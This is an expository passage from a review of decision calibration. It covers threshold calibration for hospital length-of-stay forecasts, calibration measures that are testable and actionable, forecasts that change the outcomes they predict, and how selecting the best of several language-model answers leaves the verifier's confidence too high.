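A hospital that forecasts lengths of stay has no fixed list of classes. For such outcomes, Sahoo and colleagues consider users with two actions whose loss depends on whether the outcome falls above or below some cutoff y₀, such as day 5. The Bayes decision is then to act if the forecast probability of a stay of at most y₀ days is above (or below) some level α. Threshold calibration requires average calibration within each group that such a rule can create. If F is the predicted CDF and Y the actual stay, the condition is

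Pr(F(Y) ≤ c | F(y₀) ≤ α) = c for every y₀, α and c

The forecasts are then also calibrated for the patients with F(y₀) above α. Sahoo and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the loss gap to be zero for all users of this kind.

The earlier hospital example shows how the condition works. In the variant where women had a forecast of 2 to 12 days, average calibration held, but the manager's expected loss was wrong. The forecast chance of leaving by day 5 was 50% for men and 30% for women, so a level of 40% separates the two groups, and neither is calibrated on its own.

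The recalibration algorithm finds the y₀ and α with the largest error, splits the patients there, and corrects each group with isotonic regression, which fits an adjustment that never decreases as the predicted probability rises. It repeats this until the largest error is at most ε, which takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds. In the example, one round is enough, and it changes the men's forecast to 5 to 10 days and the women's to 2 to 7. The manager still promises no beds, since 40% of the women will stay past day 5, but now expects the correct loss of 0.3.

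When the tolerance is zero, most of the difference from distribution calibration disappears here too. If every forecast is a normal distribution, each threshold rule again divides the forecasts into two groups along a straight line, this time on a chart of their means and standard deviations. The argument about thin slices then applies as before.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-III, a hospital dataset, using laboratory values at admission to predict how long patients would stay. They simulated a hospital that schedules a new patient for an elective procedure when a current patient seems likely to leave soon. The simulation covered 50 cutoffs and 50 ratios between the costs of the two mistakes. When the model output normal distributions, threshold calibration reduced the loss gap more than average or distribution calibration did, and the decisions were about as good as before.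 Results were similar on a protein dataset, except that average calibration widened the gap at some cutoffs.

They then used a more flexible model, which mixed normal distributions with Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. Even before recalibration, this model had a smaller loss gap and led to better decisions. Threshold calibration reduced the gap further. Distribution calibration, a stronger condition that in theory guarantees a zero gap, increased it and made the decisions worse. The same happened on datasets about crime, energy use and household wealth. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that too few recalibration cases had similar forecasts, so the corrections did not carry over to new data.

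### Whom the guarantee protects

The constant forecast passes all these tests, so Sahoo and colleagues warn against confusing an accurate estimate of the loss with a good decision. They also assume that acting on a forecast doesn't change the outcome. A hospital that has promised a bed for day 5 may discharge the bed's current patient earlier than it otherwise would, and the estimate would then be inaccurate.

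Zhao and colleagues say the machine-learning provider makes the guarantee to the medical provider, who treats many people. The medical provider "cannot guarantee to each patient that their expected loss is low". In the treatment example, the untreated half had a corrected forecast of 10%. If that half were 100 patients, it could consist of 90 with no chance of cancer and 10 who certainly have it. The clinic's budget would be exactly right, but the ten patients with cancer would all go untreated.

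## Checking that the guarantee holds in use

Decision calibration gives a clinic a correct budget only if the clinic's losses are of the kind the provider covered, the calibration error is small, and using the forecast does not change the cases. Work published since 2021, most of it in 2025 and 2026, examines how each condition can fail and what a user can do about it.

### Does my loss belong to the advertised set?

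When the outcome is one of a fixed list of diagnoses, decision calibration covers any losses a clinic puts in its loss table. But when the outcome is a quantity and the provider forecasts only its average, a correct forecast can still give the wrong expected loss. Suppose a ward has staff for 10 patients and pays 100 in overtime for each patient above that. If 5 patients arrive on half of the days and 15 on the other half, a forecast average of 10 is correct. A day with 10 patients would need no overtime, but the ward actually pays an average of 250 a day. Its loss is nonlinear in the number of patients, so the loss at the average outcome differs from the average loss. Tang and colleagues point out that risk-averse users often have such losses, for example investors who give extra weight to extreme losses.

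A provider can fix this by forecasting more features of the outcome. For this ward, the average number of patients above 10 would be enough. If every user's loss is a weighted sum of m features, the earlier theory applies with those features in place of the class probabilities. But wards with different staffing levels need different features, and some families of losses need infinitely many.

Tang and colleagues prove that if users always pick the single best action, any test needs at least on the order of √m cases to tell a decision-calibrated forecaster from one with a fixed error, where m is the number of features. This holds even with only two actions. The proof resembles the earlier one about two hospitals, but uses m different forecasts. In one world, each outcome lands slightly to one side of its forecast, and the side is random each time. In the other world, the side is fixed for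 each forecast, and some user's decision rule separates the forecasts that err in one direction from those that err in the other. A tester can distinguish the two worlds only after seeing some forecast twice. As in the birthday problem, that takes about √m draws, or roughly a thousand for a million features.

The required number of cases stops depending on m if users respond smoothly, which means choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss). A user with β = 10 and predicted losses of 0.4 and 0.5 picks the better action 73% of the time. With β = 100, the user picks it almost always. Zhao and colleagues used similar gradual boundaries to search for errors, but here the boundaries describe how the user chooses.

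Smooth responses weaken the no-regret guarantee. With K actions, a user's average loss may exceed the average loss under another user's rule by as much as 2ε + (log K + 1)/β, where ε is the tolerance. For three actions and losses between 0 and 1, the second term is 0.21 at β = 10 and 0.021 at β = 100. However, the number of cases in Tang and colleagues' theorem grows with β⁴, so raising β from 10 to 100 multiplies that number by 10,000.

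### Does a small measured error mean little harm?

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) say that a measure of calibration error should be testable and actionable. It is testable if a user can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a small value guarantees that acting on the forecast leads to little loss. Most of this work concerns yes-or-no outcomes.

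The most common measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between each forecast and how often the event happens when the model gives that forecast. It is actionable, but it isn't testable when a model seldom repeats a forecast. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example in which perfectly calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each forecast appears only once in the sample, so with hindsight one could replace every forecast with the outcome and score perfectly. The apparent loss from trusting the forecasts is therefore at least 1/9 in squared error, however large the sample, even though the true loss is zero.

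Another measure, distance from calibration, is how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. It can be tested, but Rossellini and colleagues show that forecasts a tiny distance from calibration can still lead to terrible decisions. In a version of their example, an event happens in 75% of cases. The model forecasts 74.9% whenever the event is going to happen and 75.1% whenever it isn't. Moving every forecast by a tenth of a percentage point, to 75%, would make the model perfectly calibrated. Yet a user who acts only when the forecast is at least 75% gets every case wrong. If the loss is 0.75 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a miss, this user's average loss is 0.375, twice what it would be with a constant forecast of 75%, and doing the opposite in every case would reduce it to zero.

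Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error. For each range of forecasts, they multiply the average difference between outcome and forecast by the share of cases in that range. The error is the largest result. In the example, it is about 0.19, so a user would notice the problem. For a user with two actions, this measure is close to decision calibration, which also adds up errors on each side of a cutoff. Compared with the best monotone rule, acting on the forecast increases the user's loss by at most twice the cutoff error. A rule is monotone if a higher forecast never changes the decision from "act" to "don't act". Rossellini and colleagues defend considering only monotone rules by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

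The restriction excludes the rule that incurs no loss in the example, because that rule is not monotone. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) work out which adjustments to a forecast a testable measure can include. It can include monotone adjustments and those that cross any cutoff only a limited number of times. The set of all adjustments that change no faster than the forecast itself is too large to test with any finite sample, because tiny changes around a cutoff, such as swapping 74.9% and 75.1%, can switch the action for any selection of cases.

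Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can be both testable and fully actionable for users who treat the exact forecast as the true probability. They therefore have the user randomly round the forecast to a neighboring multiple of 1/m, with probabilities that keep its average the same, and then pick the best action for the rounded value. With m = 32, a 30% forecast becomes about 28% two times in five and about 31% otherwise. In the 75% example, both forecasts nearly always round to 75%, which cuts the user's average loss from 0.375 to about 0.19.

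Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, applies the same rounding. If its value is at most α, the user could gain at most 4α, on a scale from 0 to 1, by systematically replacing some actions with others. Its sampling error shrinks like 1/√T for T cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is nearly the best possible rate. For the best earlier measures with the full guarantee, the error shrank like 1/T^(1/3). With a million cases, these rates give errors of 0.001 and 0.01 respectively, ignoring constants. The guarantee is still loose, since a measured value of 0.05 allows an avoidable loss of up to 0.2.

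### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

A user may find that a forecast passes some calibration tests and fails others, or may know only which tests the provider ran. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* treats the passed tests as limits on what the true probabilities could be. The user then chooses the policy with the best worst-case average result within those limits. This means acting on the forecast directly if it is fully calibrated, and ignoring it if nothing is known about its calibration.

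The transition between the two is abrupt. Decision calibration, which for a user with K actions amounts to K facts, one per action, is enough to make acting directly the best worst-case policy, and further calibration tests don't change this. Given these facts, acting directly earns exactly what the forecast predicts, whatever the true probabilities are. Every forecast might be exactly right, and in that case no other policy earns more, so no other policy can have a better worst case.

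The theorem assumes that the K facts hold exactly and that the user cares only about the average result. It doesn't guarantee that acting directly is best in the user's actual situation.

If the K facts don't hold, the user should sometimes depart from the forecast. Suppose a model is right on average only within broad bins, and its forecasts between 10% and 20% average 13%. The clinic with a 17% treatment cutoff has a patient with a forecast of 19%. If the clinic acted directly on the forecast, it would treat this patient, but under the worst-case policy it would use the bin's average of 13% and not treat them.

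An experiment on bike rentals and California house prices compared such caution with acting directly on the forecasts. The models were neural networks trained on squared error, which makes errors uncorrelated with forecasts when training converges. The cautious policy relied only on that property. On ordinary test data, it earned 0.463 against 0.474 for direct action on bikes and 0.207 against 0.216 on houses, or 2% to 4% less. On data altered to hurt direct action as much as that property allowed, it earned 0.412 against 0.393 on bikes and 0.166 against 0.155 on houses, or 5% to 7% more. Because this worst case was constructed, the figures don't show how often a user would meet such conditions.

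### Outcomes that react to the forecast

All these tests compare forecasts with outcomes, but acting on a forecast can change the outcomes. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy and reserves it for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, although their tumors respond to it better.

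In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive six months with treatment. If the second group goes untreated, its survival falls to 20%. The model then separates the two groups better than before, so a hospital that monitors only this ability would consider it a success. A calibration check would show that the 40% forecast is now too high. But if the hospital responds by recalibrating the model to forecast 20%, the forecast is correct again and the patients remain untreated.

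Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a model that adds one yes-or-no feature to a policy of treating everyone or nobody. They prove that if the model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it changed nothing. Worse calibration after deployment can mean that the model helped. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients should have one than the model predicted.

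Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always learn efficiently to make calibrated forecasts, however the forecasts affect outcomes, as long as it can randomize them. But calibrated forecasts can still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose depositors react to a published forecast that their bank will fail. A forecast of 50% frightens enough of them to give the bank a 50% chance of failing, while a forecast of 0% keeps them calm and the bank survives. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the 50% forecast is uninformative and does a lot of damage.

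Some forecasts make themselves wrong, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a single correct forecast may not exist in such cases. One does exist if the forecaster conditions on observed facts that account for the forecast's whole effect on the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, this could mean giving each patient's chance of survival with and without treatment. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, show that one predictor can encode the best decision rules for many objectives even when decisions affect outcomes. One model can therefore still serve many users, but its provider must learn how decisions affect outcomes as well as what usually happens.

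### Choosing among a language model's answers

Some language models now do a job similar to the skin-lesion classifier's. *Large Decision Models* (2026) describes models that read a text, a question and a list of labels, and return a probability for every label in a single pass. A company might use one to route support tickets or rate the severity of an incident. The loss table, the Bayes decision and the loss gap all apply directly to these models. However, users can supply a new list of labels with every request, so a model recalibrated on one set of tasks may not be calibrated on the next.

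A model's probability estimates can also be too high for answers that were selected using those estimates. A common way to get better answers is to generate several, have a second model (the verifier) estimate the probability that each is correct, and return the one with the highest estimate. Zhuang, Su and colleagues tested this in *StartLux-Decision* (2026) with a nine-billion-parameter verifier. When the verifier gave individual answers an 80% to 90% probability of being correct, 92% were correct. When the system returned the highest-rated of 32 answers, only 78% of the returned answers in that range were correct, although the verifier was the same.

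Picking the answer with the highest score favors answers that the verifier has overrated. The losing scores are also informative, because if the best of 32 answers scores only 85%, the other 31 scored lower, which suggests that the problem is hard. Zhuang and colleagues grouped answers with 80% to 90% confidence by the average score of their competitors. Accuracy was 75.6% when the competitors scored low and 98.3% when they scored high. In the original theory of decision calibration, each action depends on one forecast. Here, returning an answer depends on all 32 forecasts, so checking answers one at a time misses the error.

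The effect appeared with more than one verifier. Zhuang and colleagues tested nine, mainly on arithmetic and reasoning problems. After ordinary recalibration, confidence in the selected answers was too high in 111 of 113 pairings of an answering model with a verifier when there were 16 candidates. They also set confidence thresholds meant to keep errors among accepted answers below 5%. Thresholds based on individual answers missed this target after selection in 44 of 67 pairings, while thresholds based on selected answers met it in all 67.

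They correct this by recalibrating the whole procedure. They run the selection on problems with known answers, then fit a model that uses the returned answer's confidence, the average score of all the candidates and the number of candidates to predict whether that answer is correct. They then adjust the model's predictions with isotonic regression. They made similar corrections for systems that send uncertain questions to longer reasoning or a larger model. Across 184 settings, confidence had ranged from 11.7 points below accuracy to 20.5 points above it. After correction, it was always within 2.7 points of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, however, it was still up to 6.1 points too high.

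The correction also needs enough labeled problems. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) describes tests with only 74 and 122 calibration problems. Calibrating on selected answers restored the error guarantee, but with 32 candidates the system accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main cases, so the guarantee was of little use there.

Open-ended answers fit the theory less well because they have no fixed list of possible outcomes for a model to assign probabilities to. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence in words, but *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) calls this costly and often impractical at large scale. It also finds that when a model reasons before choosing a label, overconfidence in the reasoning carries over to the label's probability.

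A verifier removes the need for the missing list by marking every answer "correct" or "incorrect", but this discards distinctions that a loss function depends on. A medical summary with a misspelled name and one with a tenfold error in a dose would both be marked incorrect. Even from a perfectly calibrated 90% chance that a summary is correct, a doctor can't work out how harmful an error would be.
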